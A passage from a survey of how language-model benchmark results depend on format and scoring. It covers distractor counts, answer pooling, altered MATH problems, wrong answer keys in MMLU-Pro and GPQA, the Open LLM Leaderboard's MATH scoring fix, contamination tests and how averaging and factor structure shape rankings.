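Gemma's score fell by 27 points only because it made fewer lucky guesses. Llama's fell by 20.5 points, and guessing explains about 14 of them. The rest must come from questions that Llama could answer only when it had few wrong options to rule out. The standard correction for guessing does not remove this effect.

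The difficulty of the distractors can matter more than their number. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) kept 30 correct answers fixed and raised the number of options from 4 to 100. The score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview fell from 99.98% to 98.98% when the distractors were easy, and from 98.8% to 85.7% when they covered the full range of difficulty. Guessing could account for less than half a point of the four-option scores, so nearly all of the larger drop came from the distractors.

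Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, extended MMLU-Pro from 10 answer options to 15 and then 20. They made the new distractors by altering existing ones, for instance by flipping a sign or changing a unit. As the number of options rose, activity in the model's last layer became concentrated in fewer dimensions. The same happened with harder mathematics problems and longer texts, so they treat this concentration as a sign of difficulty.

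This result does not show how many points scores fall because of the extra options. The lower odds of guessing correctly would have little effect, since a model that answers half the questions correctly and guesses on the rest would score 55% with 10 options and 52.5% with 20. Some of the new distractors are also easy to reject. In one sample question, the task is to find the greatest negative number in a set, and the added options include 4 and 125.

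Familiarity with a format also affects scores. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), researchers trained two models on 8,004 MMLU-Pro questions, in versions with different numbers of options, and tested them on 1,413 others. The models generally did best when the test questions had the same number of options as the training questions, or close to it. A developer who trains a model on ten-option questions may therefore gain an advantage on MMLU-Pro that is unrelated to the model's knowledge.

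### Answer pooling

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) made existing questions harder without writing new options. Their method, answer pooling, combines the options from several questions on one topic into a single shuffled list and has the model match each question to an answer.

For example, suppose one question asks for Saturn's largest moon and offers Titan, Phobos and Charon, and another asks for Jupiter's largest moon and offers Ganymede, Triton and Miranda. A model might know nothing about Titan or Ganymede but know that the other four moons orbit neither Saturn nor Jupiter. In the usual format, it gets both questions right by elimination. In the pooled format, each question offers all six moons. The model can still reject four, but it has to guess between Titan and Ganymede, so its expected score drops from 100% to 50%.

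Eltahir and colleagues call this drop the elimination credit:

elimination credit = multiple-choice accuracy − pooled accuracy on the same questions

Pooling does not disadvantage a model that knows both answers, provided that each question has only one correct option in the pool. It does make a whole group harder to guess correctly. For N questions and M pooled options, each usable once, the probability of guessing every answer correctly is (M − N)!/M!. In the example this is 4!/6!, or 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 9 for two separate three-option questions.

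They pooled three questions at a time for MMLU-Pro, giving 30 options, and five at a time for GPQA, giving 20. The table shows six of the 11 models tested.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, usual | Pooled | Credit | GPQA, usual | Pooled | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.8% | 88.6% | 1.2 | 88.7% | 81.2% | 7.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 68.7% | 7.8 | 65.5% | 50.8% | 14.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 72.5% | 51.8% | 20.7 | 51.1% | 37.6% | 13.5 |
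| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.1% | 59.7% | 9.4 | 54.2% | 45.3% | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6% | 25.0% | 17.6 | 31.6% | 23.4% | 8.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 31.2% | 11.2 | 31.1% | 29.9% | 1.2 |

Every model lost accuracy on both benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, lost 1.2 points and the weakest, Gemma 3 12B, lost 11.2. Rebuilding the groups at random can change a score by up to three points, so the strongest model's loss could be zero. Lucky guesses, rather than elimination, usually account for a small part of the credit. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, they account for about 4 of the 17.6 points.

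Eltahir and colleagues conclude that the credit is largest for the weakest models. That holds roughly on QuALITY, a reading test, but not on GPQA, where the weakest model, Gemma 3 12B, lost only 1.2 points. It probably lost so little because its score was already close to 25%, which is what a model gets by guessing among four options. On QuALITY, between 82% and 97% of models' choices from the pool were among the question's own four options, so models can usually tell which options belong to which question. If they can do this on GPQA too, a model that guesses from the pool will still score about 25%.

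A pooled prompt is longer and more complicated, which could itself lower scores. As a control, Eltahir and colleagues replaced every wrong option in the pool with the correct answer to a question from another group. Five models that averaged 75.8% on QuALITY in the usual format scored 59.6% with ordinary pools and 84.2% with unrelated options. The long list and the matching task therefore did not lower scores when the extra options were easy to dismiss. Comparing many plausible options at once may still lower scores in a way this control would not detect. They ran the control only on QuALITY and an image benchmark, so applying the result to MMLU-Pro and GPQA is an inference.

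Eltahir and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning where they could, and set OpenAI's gpt-oss models, in which it cannot be switched off, to their lowest effort. The credits would probably be smaller with extended reasoning, because a model that can calculate an answer before looking for it in the list has less need to eliminate options.

Pooling can also test whether a model detects that the correct answer is missing. Eltahir and colleagues deleted some correct answers and allowed "none" as a reply. Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose an option for 31% of the affected questions on MMLU-Pro and 38% on GPQA, and the Qwen models did so for at least 90% on every benchmark. The standard versions of these tests cannot reveal this weakness because they always include a correct option.

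### New numbers in MATH problems

Hong, Wu and colleagues changed the numbers in 115 problems from the MATH test set to test whether models solve published problems from memory (*Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*). For each problem they wrote a small program that picks new numbers, inserts them into the original text and calculates the new answer. They generated five new versions of each problem, 575 in all, and ran 33 models from early 2025 or before on the originals and the new versions.

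| Model | Original problems | New numbers | Drop | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 92.5% | 7.5 | 85.2% |
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 4.9 | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.8% | 72.7% | 15.1 | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 6.8 | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.6% | 67.7% | 15.0 | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 39.1% | 24.5% | 14.6 | 6.1% |

All 33 models scored lower on the versions with new numbers, by 4.5 to 15.1 points and by 9.9 on average. Memorisation would explain these drops, including the large one for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Harder questions could also explain them, although Hong and colleagues adjusted the numbers by hand to keep the difficulty similar and found no significant rise in calculation errors.

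One of their examples suggests that the adjustment was imperfect. The original problem has a right triangle with shorter sides of 10 and 24, so the longest side is exactly 26 and the answer is 5/13. A new version has shorter sides of 16 and 10, so the longest side is √356 and the answer is a rounded decimal, 0.85. Random replacements usually don't work out as neatly as the numbers that competition writers choose.

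The same experiment gives better evidence against memorisation as the main cause. Hong and colleagues also turned 115 programming exercises from the website LeetCode into mathematics problems, because models were unlikely to have been trained on them in that form. Changing the numbers in these problems lowered the average score by 9.8 points, almost exactly as much as on MATH. If memorised answers had caused most of the drop on MATH, the drop on the LeetCode problems should have been smaller. The comparison is imperfect because LeetCode publishes worked examples that may also have been in the models' training data.

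DeepSeek-R1's errors are concentrated in a few problems, so they do not look like random slips. It solved all 115 originals, but for seven of them it failed at least four of the five new versions. Those seven problems account for at least 28 of its 43 errors. GPT-4o and o3-mini each had seven problems with the same pattern. If these are largely the same seven, the new versions may be at fault, for example because of an awkward calculation or a wrong answer from the program. The drop of about ten points is therefore better read as an upper limit on the effect of memorisation than as an estimate of it.

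### Right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models are right every time, whereas most published scores count a question as solved if the model gets it right once, or average over several attempts. The Google team wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A model answers each prompt four times and gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

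The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they got full credit for only 85.8% of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on families. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got full credit for 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of families. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families.

The size of this gap does not carry over to the six sets. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four attempts, which selects for inconsistency. The six sets also contain only text, whereas *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than half of Kelly and colleagues' prompts include an image and that visual errors caused 73% of wrong answers.

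Suppose a model scores 95% on GPQA Diamond. It may always get the same 188 questions right and always miss the other ten. Or it may have a 95% chance of getting each question right, in which case four attempts at each would all be correct on only 81% of the questions. A single run cannot distinguish between these cases. Evaluators already sample repeatedly to reduce noise, and they could tell the cases apart by reporting how often every attempt at a question was right as well as the average. On the leaderboard's four likelihood-scored benchmarks, repeating the same prompt would have given the same result, so evaluators would have needed variants of the questions.

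### Which changes affect the ranking

Lowering the chance level is the format change least likely to alter the ranking of models. If models either know an answer or guess at random, changing the number of options compresses or stretches all their scores but keeps them in the same order. More tempting distractors, a new option order and space to write out reasoning can all change that order, because models differ in how much they depend on eliminating options, on the position of options and on written reasoning.

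Pooling and new numbers left the models in broadly the same order. The rank correlation between the usual and pooled formats was 0.96 on MMLU-Pro and 0.94 on GPQA, and the correlation between the 33 models' scores on original and altered MATH problems was 0.98. But these groups include very weak and very strong models, which would stay far apart in almost any format.

Models with similar scores can swap ranks when a benchmark is altered. Gemma 4 26B led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 3.4 points on MMLU-Pro in the usual format and trailed it by 7.9 in the pooled format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B led GPT-4o by 4.3 points on the original MATH problems and trailed it by 4.0 on the altered problems. Gemma's 3.4-point lead is twice the minimum detectable difference for MMLU-Pro under Miller's assumptions, so a lead can be statistically reliable and still depend on the format.

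A format can also hide most of the difference between two models. When Wang and colleagues had models answer MMLU-Pro directly, GPT-4-Turbo scored 48.4% and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-3-medium scored 47.5%. With a chain of thought, they scored 63.7% and 55.7%. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran MMLU-Pro without a chain of thought, would have shown two such models as nearly equal.

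## Audits of answer keys, scoring programs and contamination

Experiments that change a benchmark's format still rely on its answer key and scoring program. Auditors check both by reading individual questions, keys, replies and code. They look for three kinds of fault. A wrong key lowers the scores of models that answer correctly. A scoring program that rejects correct answers mainly lowers the scores of models that write them in a form it can't read. Contamination raises the scores of models that saw the questions in training.

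### Using models' answers to find wrong keys

Checking every key by hand takes too long on a large benchmark, so auditors use models' answers to decide which questions to read. On a sound question, stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones. If they match it less often, the key may be wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a number for each question. They ran 114 models on about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks and used an item response formula with four parameters:

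P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The added parameter, d, is the success rate that an extremely strong model would approach. Land and Bikel fitted the formula to each question twice. With d fixed at 1, success rises towards 100% as ability grows, and with d fixed at 0 it falls towards zero. They then compared the two fits:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, which measures how well the curve fits the answers. If Δℓ is positive, the falling curve fits better and the question is suspect.

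This rule flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those analysed. GPT-5.4 then weighed other models' arguments for and against each key. It judged 81% of the flagged keys wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding debatable ones, it judged 95% of the keys wrong.

These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5.4, not with people. Land and Bikel also read the most suspicious questions, except those in GPQA, but they don't report how many faults they confirmed. They noticed that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a key when a question had more than one defensible answer. If strong models share a mistake, a correct key could also look wrong to both the formula and GPT-5.4. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, did nearly as well, with 91.5% for the top 200 and 79% for the top 874.

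*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers better evidence because experts made the final judgement. Its method flags questions on which success correlates poorly with success on the rest of the benchmark. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed that up to 84% of the flagged questions were invalid. In two benchmarks that other researchers had already cleaned, an expert using the method found another 16 invalid questions.

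Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, tried replacing the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities. The correct answer should then be obvious, so they flagged any question that models still got wrong. On MMLU, this found only a small share of the errors that experts had identified. One likely reason is that when the key is wrong, the replacement removes the true answer. The mistaken key is then the only plausible option, so models choose it and the question isn't flagged.

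### Wrong keys in MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the best-known audit of this kind, experts found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed from the original MMLU. MMLU-Pro took more than half of its questions from MMLU, and its builders missed some faults when they reviewed it before release.

Land and Bikel's audit covers three of the six sets, each in an altered or partial form.

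| Set | Questions analysed | Flagged | Main cause on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, questions reused in JudgeBench | 97 | 14 (14%) | Added options |
| GPQA Diamond | 165 | 6 (4%) | Not settled |
| MATH, converted to multiple choice | 4,861 | 21 (0.4%) | Duplicate options |

JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell which of two replies to a question is correct. It includes only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others. This leaves out the many questions that GPT-4o always got right, which are less likely to have wrong answer keys, so the 14% error rate is probably well above the rate in MMLU-Pro as a whole.

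The individual cases are more informative. One question asks how far a hawk's prey travels along a curve as it falls from 180 metres. The height is y = 180 − x²/45, so the prey lands at x = 90, and the length of its path is

∫₀⁹⁰ √(1 + 4x²/2025) dx = 209.1 metres.

The textbook answer to one MMLU-Pro question is 209.1. MMLU-Pro lists this value as option F but marks option B, 198.7, as correct. Land and Bikel trace the error to the conversion of the original problem into a ten-option question.

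In another case, the key was sound until GPT-4-Turbo added new options. The original MMLU question asks for the most common way a virus kills a cell, and the answer is that it triggers apoptosis, the cell's self-destruction. In one of the added options, the cell explodes through rapid replication. This describes lysis, which textbooks also give as the most common way. A third question, on choosing an opinion leader for a publicity campaign, asks which of four qualities is "NOT listed", without naming the list. MMLU-Pro copied it from MMLU with its original four options, so the fault was already in MMLU.

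*Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) gives further evidence that adding options can leave a question with more than one correct answer. Two reviewers checked 200 questions to which its author had added borrowed options. One found 47 with this problem, and the other found 31 and left 25 unresolved. About half of the sample had already been flagged as suspicious, so these counts overstate the problem for the full set. The reviewers also disagreed considerably, though neither was an expert in the subjects.

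MATH did much better. Land and Bikel read the 16 most suspicious questions, and all of them had two options with the same meaning. One question asked for a point in polar coordinates and offered (4, π) twice, with different spacing in the code. The conversion to multiple choice introduced these faults, so they do not affect the original MATH. The method flagged only two of the 1,283 Level 5 problems analysed. It would miss a wrong key that strong models had memorised, but it found no sign of widespread errors.

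For GPQA Diamond, Land and Bikel assumed that the keys were correct, because checking them requires specialist knowledge. They suggest that on the six flagged questions weak models guessed while strong ones chose a plausible distractor, but a wrong key would produce the same pattern.

For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked solutions with known errors, experts checked the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. They marked seven (3.5%) as unreliable because they disagreed with the question's writer. For several of these, one of GPQA's original checkers had also expressed doubt. Reviewing written solutions makes experts more likely to notice a fault than only answering the questions would, but it may also have drawn them towards the writer's view.

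### What a 5% error rate does to scores

Suppose a share e of a benchmark's keys is wrong. If a model answers a share k of the sound questions correctly and agrees with a share m of the wrong keys, then

score = (1 − e)k + em.

If 5% of questions have wrong keys (e = 5%), a perfect model that never agrees with a wrong key scores 95%. Under the same conditions, two models that answer 98% and 96% of the sound questions correctly score 93.1% and 91.2%. The gap between them shrinks only from 2 points to 1.9, but the second model appears to make about 1.3 times as many mistakes as the first, when it actually makes twice as many on the sound questions.

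The distortion is more serious if the models' answers match the wrong keys at different rates. If the weaker model matches half of them and the stronger one matches none, the weaker model scores 93.7%, higher than the stronger one. The weaker model might match wrong keys because its training data included the test or because it makes the same error as the question's writer. A difference of 38 percentage points in match rates is enough to cancel the stronger model's lead.

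With seven wrong keys, a model that answered every GPQA Diamond question correctly would score at most 96.5%. In September 2026, the best score recorded by Vals AI was 95.45%, or 189 correct answers out of 198. The third-best model was 0.75 points behind, or one and a half questions, so a few doubtful keys could change the ranking of the top models.

The Stanford AI Lab reports that up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, are flawed, although the 88 flawed questions it counts would be nearly 7% of the usual test set of 1,319. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score in the comparison before revision and the second-highest afterwards. Such a large change in rank is possible because strong models score nearly the same on an easy test, so a few dozen questions can separate first place from last.

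Removing bad questions does not always change how models rank. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested models on 3,076 medical questions. They flagged questions that all 12 of their main models missed and on which at least eight chose the same wrong option. Dropping the flagged questions raised every model's score and left the ranking unchanged except for one former tie. But the flagging rule makes this result likely, because dropping a question that every model missed doesn't change how many correct answers each model has. The result shows that a fault shared by all models leaves their order intact, but it is weaker evidence about faults that affect some models more than others.

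### How MATH scores changed in February 2025

The largest scoring fault found in the six sets was in the Open LLM Leaderboard's program for MATH. In July 2024, a user reported in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* (invalid-access, 2024) that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored only 2.72, or 36 correct answers out of 1,324, which is implausibly low for a strong model. Another user suspected that the program was misreading the answers.

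The old program extracted the answer from the reply, converted it into a mathematical expression with SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and compared the result with the key. Hugging Face found faults in all three stages.

| Stage | Answer | What the old program did |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's 1/9" | Found no answer |
| Extraction | 5, inside a LaTeX box | Found no answer |
| Conversion | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Read it as 0 |
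| Conversion | 100%, an interval or a matrix | Failed to read it |
| Comparison | 0.333333 and 1/3 | Treated them as different |
| Comparison | k = 1 and 1 | Treated them as different |

The program looked for an answer between the phrases "Final answer is" and "I hope it is correct", which the solved examples in the prompt had used. A model could therefore lose the point by boxing its answer, as Hendrycks and colleagues had originally required for MATH. The program also rejected correct answers that did use the phrases. The leaderboard already measured instruction following with IFEval, so the MATH score did not need to test whether a model copied the form of the examples.

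Hugging Face replaced the scoring program with a new one, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted by then. On average, a model was credited with 61 more correct answers, which raised its MATH score by 4.66 points. Scores rose most in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), probably because answers in these subjects are often sets or matrices. A few models gained nearly 90 points in one of these subjects.

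The gains were very uneven. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek's models, which usually put their answers in a box, almost tripled. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the MATH ranking, and models derived from Qwen filled most of the places just below them. The top four models on the overall leaderboard kept their places, but many others rose by 200 places or more.

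MATH counted for a sixth of the overall average, so the typical gain in MATH score raised the average by only 0.78 points. A model whose MATH score rose from 15 to 30 gained 2.5 points on the average, slightly more than the smallest difference that the average could reliably detect. Error bars would not have revealed these mistakes, because the scoring program made the same ones every time.

### Answers cut short and instructions met on paper

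GPQA needs only a letter, but a program can still fail to find it. Nordfors (2026), in *The Metanym Game*, describes a run of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Diamond questions with a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply. The limit left 103 of the 198 replies without a readable answer, and 82 of the others were correct. The score depends on what the evaluator does with the unreadable replies:

- counting them as wrong gives 41%;
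- picking a random option for each, as the MMLU-Pro program does, gives about 54% on average;
- leaving them out gives 86%.

None of these figures is a fair estimate. Harder questions tend to need longer answers, so the readable replies probably come from the easier questions. Vals AI recorded 95.45% for a preview version of the same model.

Faults this large seem to be uncommon in published GPQA results. The research organisation Epoch AI compared developers' own Diamond scores with scores from its independent runs and found that most matched. This also suggests developers rarely gain much on GPQA by choosing a favourable set-up. It does not rule out contamination, which would raise both scores.

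Scoring errors still occur when a language model extracts the answers. In one puzzle that Land and Bikel examined, the prompt required the answer in bold, and the reply ended with "bold 4". The correct answer was 4, but the extracting model took "bold" as the answer and marked the reply wrong.

Programs that check whether replies follow instructions can make the opposite mistake and accept a poor reply. The clearest evidence comes from RewardBench 2, a test for models that rate replies. It includes 112 prompts with instructions like those in IFBench, IFEval's successor, and each prompt has one reply that passes the program's check and three that fail. Land and Bikel's method flagged 23 of these prompts because strong models tended to prefer a failing reply. Often the passing reply followed the instruction literally, while a failing one came closer to what the user wanted.

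The program was not necessarily wrong in these cases, because it checked only one condition while the strong models had to choose the best reply overall. IFEval's programs also check only stated conditions, so its scores don't measure the overall quality of a reply.

### Testing for contamination

Outsiders can rarely search a developer's training data, so most tests for contamination are indirect, such as searching the web for MMLU questions or testing models on MATH problems with the numbers changed.

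*VeRA* (2026) introduces 871 variants of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and tests 16 models on both sets, with each model answering every question five times. The average score was 79.27% on the originals and 79.42% on the variants. Changes for individual models ranged from a drop of 2.3 points for MiniMax M2 to a gain of 3.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking. If these models had relied heavily on memorised answers, most should have done worse on the variants.

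The evidence is still weak, and the team does not use it as a test of familiarity. Language models validated the answers to the variants, which may have favoured questions that models find easy and could therefore hide a drop due to memorisation. A model that remembers an original question may also be able to answer a close variant.

Another contamination test is to give a model only the answer options and have it reconstruct the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the strongest models could do this for about a quarter of their medical questions. A model can sometimes infer the question from distinctive options, so success does not prove it saw the question in training. The models were about as accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct as on those they could, which suggests that memorization contributed little to their scores.

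Wrong answer keys can also help detect contamination, because agreement with them suggests that a model has seen them or makes the same mistake. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that rates replies, agreed with 78% of the suspect labels in tests of which reply people prefer, compared with 38% for similar models. This may be due to contamination, or the developer may have tuned the model to do well on these benchmarks. No model of this type stood out on the multiple-choice versions of GPQA, MATH and GSM8K, but these contain only 32 flagged questions, too few to rule out contamination.

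### Restricted access and the ageing of public questions

People must request access to GPQA's questions, so web crawlers can't collect the original files and accidental contamination is less likely. The restriction can't stop someone with access from copying the questions, or a developer from deliberately training on them. Hugging Face lists about 69,500 downloads of the dataset, so many copies are outside the builders' control.

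Even careful research can spread benchmark questions and answers. Land and Bikel's paper quotes the opening words of six Diamond questions and gives the keyed answers. The *FindTheFlaws* dataset includes step-by-step solutions to 191 Diamond questions. JudgeBench and RM-Bench, which both test models that rate replies, also reuse benchmark material. JudgeBench contains MMLU-Pro questions, and RM-Bench contains MATH problems with right and wrong solutions. Errors in the answer keys are copied too, as happened with the hawk question.

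Developers can try to remove test questions from training data. Hugging Face's list of test sets to filter out for its SmolLM3 model includes GPQA Diamond. A filter that compares text will catch exact copies but can miss paraphrases, translations and solutions that do not repeat the question.

Public questions also become less useful without entering the training data. If a developer tries several training methods and keeps the one with the best GPQA score, the final model is partly fitted to GPQA even if it never trained on its questions. Models also improve. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credits GPQA with "remarkable staying power" but calls it "clearly saturated". A rising score on a public test can reflect any of these causes, and separating them requires new questions of similar difficulty that no developer has seen.

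## What thousands of leaderboard entries show about averaging

Even with sound questions and correct answer keys, someone has to choose how to combine six scores into one. The Open LLM Leaderboard is the best record of how that choice affects rankings, because Hugging Face ran the same six tests on 4,576 models.

Those 4,576 models are not independent observations, because many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, as *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out. A copy of the table on Hugging Face lists two models, T-VisStar-7B-v0.1 and T-VisStar-v0.1, with identical scores on all six benchmarks. Correlations calculated from the table are therefore less precise than the number of rows suggests, and they mostly describe the popular model families. They also can't show why two benchmarks agree, since nobody varied the models' training while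 holding everything else constant.

### Which benchmarks move together

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) calculated the rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. All 15 correlations were positive. BBH and MMLU-Pro were nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.96 overall and between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subgroups, such as Qwen models or models of similar size. MATH and MuSR had a correlation of 0.50, and IFEval and MuSR only 0.32.

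IFEval differs from the other benchmarks largely because its format, as Hugging Face acknowledges, favours models tuned for chat. The effect is clear in two versions of the same 01.AI model.

| Model | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-34B (base) | 28.4 | 42.7 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 11.2 | 40.7 | 25.6 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 60.7 | 44.3 | 27.7 | 15.3 | 13.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 |

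The chat version's average is 7.7 points higher, and IFEval accounts for 70% of the difference. The chat version scores slightly lower on MMLU-Pro. Only the chat version ran with a chat template, so part of the gain may come from the prompt format.

Correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. In a subset of 188 models that over-represents well-known ones, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.635 between MATH and MuSR. They attribute the change of sign largely to the mix of model sizes, but adjusting for size within the subset changed the correlation only to −0.625. The way the models were selected may be a better explanation. If models become well known by having a high average, those that are weak on MATH must be strong on other benchmarks, so MATH and MuSR will be negatively correlated in the subset even if they are not across all models.

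### How much one factor explains

Factor analysis divides the variation in each benchmark's scores into a part shared with the other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark. Psychologists developed it for human tests, but *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) stresses that the analogy with language models is mathematical rather than cognitive.

In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) fitted a single factor to the normalised scores of 1,543 models. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the squared loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains.

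| Benchmark | Loading | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.970 | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.955 | 91% |
| GPQA | 0.652 | 43% |
| IFEval | 0.591 | 35% |
| MATH | 0.567 | 32% |
| MuSR | 0.547 | 30% |

On average, the factor explains 54% of the variance, or 59% with raw scores. The figures for GPQA and MuSR are low partly because these tests are short, and random error in a short test weakens its correlation with the other benchmarks.

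Other analyses give higher figures. Sha and Zhao found that one dimension captured 75.6% of the variance across all 4,576 models. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, including variance specific to one benchmark. This method usually gives a higher percentage than a common factor does, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

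*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in Artificial Analysis' results for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a figure of 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, including MATH and GPQA Diamond. The five did not include MMLU-Pro, whose correlation with the programming benchmark HumanEval was only 0.04, so a different choice of benchmarks could have produced a much lower figure.

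In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers 16 AI agent systems, one component explained 67.1% of the variance in benchmark scores but only 32.0% of the variance in results on individual tasks. Some of this drop comes from random error, since a result on one task is much noisier than an average over many. The rest comes from real variation that averaging within each benchmark had removed.

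### What the factor leaves out

Sha and Zhao summarise how many separate things a suite measures with a quantity called effective dimensionality:

ED = 1 / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the share of the variance on component i. It is 1 if a single component explains everything and 6 if six components explain equal shares. The leaderboard's value is 1.7. Removing MMLU-Pro changes it by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval changes it by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark.

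Hardy and colleagues looked for the remaining structure in the answers to individual questions. Their preferred formula gives each model a general ability g and a separate ability sₖ for each benchmark k:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·g + aₖ·sₖ − b))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a and aₖ set how strongly success on it depends on each ability. The general ability rose steadily with model size. The ability specific to IFEval was not clearly related to size but was strongly related to instruction tuning and the use of a chat template. In a separate analysis of benchmark scores, the contributor category (who submitted a model and how well they documented it) accounted for about 9% of the variance, and the model's architecture accounted for 4%.

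The correlations that remain after removing the general factor are harder to interpret. In Federiakin's normalised data, the largest was between BBH and MuSR, which he attributes to a shared need for multi-step reasoning. In the raw data, the final model did not include that correlation, and the largest was between GPQA and MuSR. These correlations are weak evidence about distinct skills, because subtracting the benefit of guessing changes the pattern.

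### One ability, or shared training and format

The general factor could be a real ability that helps with every task. Its close tie to model size supports this, as does its appearance in Artificial Analysis' data, which come from a different set of tests.

It could also reflect how developers build and test models. A company that can afford a larger model can usually afford better data too, and will probably tune the model on many popular kinds of task. On the leaderboard, BBH and MMLU-Pro also shared a format: the prompts included solved examples, and the option the model rated most likely counted as its answer. A model that handled this format well would have scored higher on both. The shared format may be one reason why scores on these two benchmarks agree so closely, but it cannot explain everything, because a general factor also appears in suites with other formats.

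Leaderboard data cannot separate these explanations, because model size, training data and tuning changed together. Training experiments can help separate them. Pyatkin and colleagues used such experiments to show that a model's IFEval score can rise sharply while the general quality of its replies falls. Federiakin treats the factor as a summary of the scores, not necessarily their cause. This reading is safer, and it implies that the factor may change when developers train models differently.

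The best models show signs of such a change. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by average score and calculated the effective dimensionality of groups of 500 neighbouring models. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 among fairly strong models, then rose to 2.52 at the top. A single number therefore describes the leaders less well than the models just below them.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

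Each benchmark made up a sixth of the leaderboard's average, but this did not give them equal influence on the ranking. If every model had the same GPQA score, GPQA would have no effect on the order, whatever its weight. The effective weight of benchmark i is its share of the variance in the average:

effective weightᵢ = wᵢ · Cov(xᵢ, A) / Var(A)

where wᵢ is the stated weight, xᵢ the benchmark's scores and A the average. These shares add up to 1. A benchmark has a large share if its scores are widely spread and tend to rise with the average.

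The ranges in the Hugging Face table give a rough idea of the spread, although each depends on only the best and worst model.

| Benchmark | Range of normalised scores | Largest difference it could make to the average |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0 to 90 | 15.0 points |
| BBH | 0.25 to 76.7 | 12.7 |
| MATH, Level 5 | 0 to 71.5 | 11.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0 to 70 | 11.7 |
| MuSR | 0 to 38.7 | 6.5 |
| GPQA | 0 to 29.4 | 4.9 |

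IFEval could move the average three times as far as GPQA could. GPQA and MuSR had the smallest ranges, although they were among the noisiest of the six benchmarks.

IFEval can outweigh the other five benchmarks combined. Yi-1.5-9B-Chat averages 29.5 and PHI-4-Hindi 27.5, although PHI-4-Hindi did better on every benchmark except IFEval, where it scored 0.8 and the Yi model 60.5. Without IFEval, PHI-4-Hindi would average 32.8 and the Yi model 23.3. The 0.8 is suspiciously low, given that the untuned Llama-2-7B got 25. PHI-4-Hindi ran without a chat template, and a fault in the set-up may well have decided which model ranked higher.

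### Three ways to reverse a ranking

Suppose three models take a four-option knowledge test, a mathematics test and an instruction-following test.

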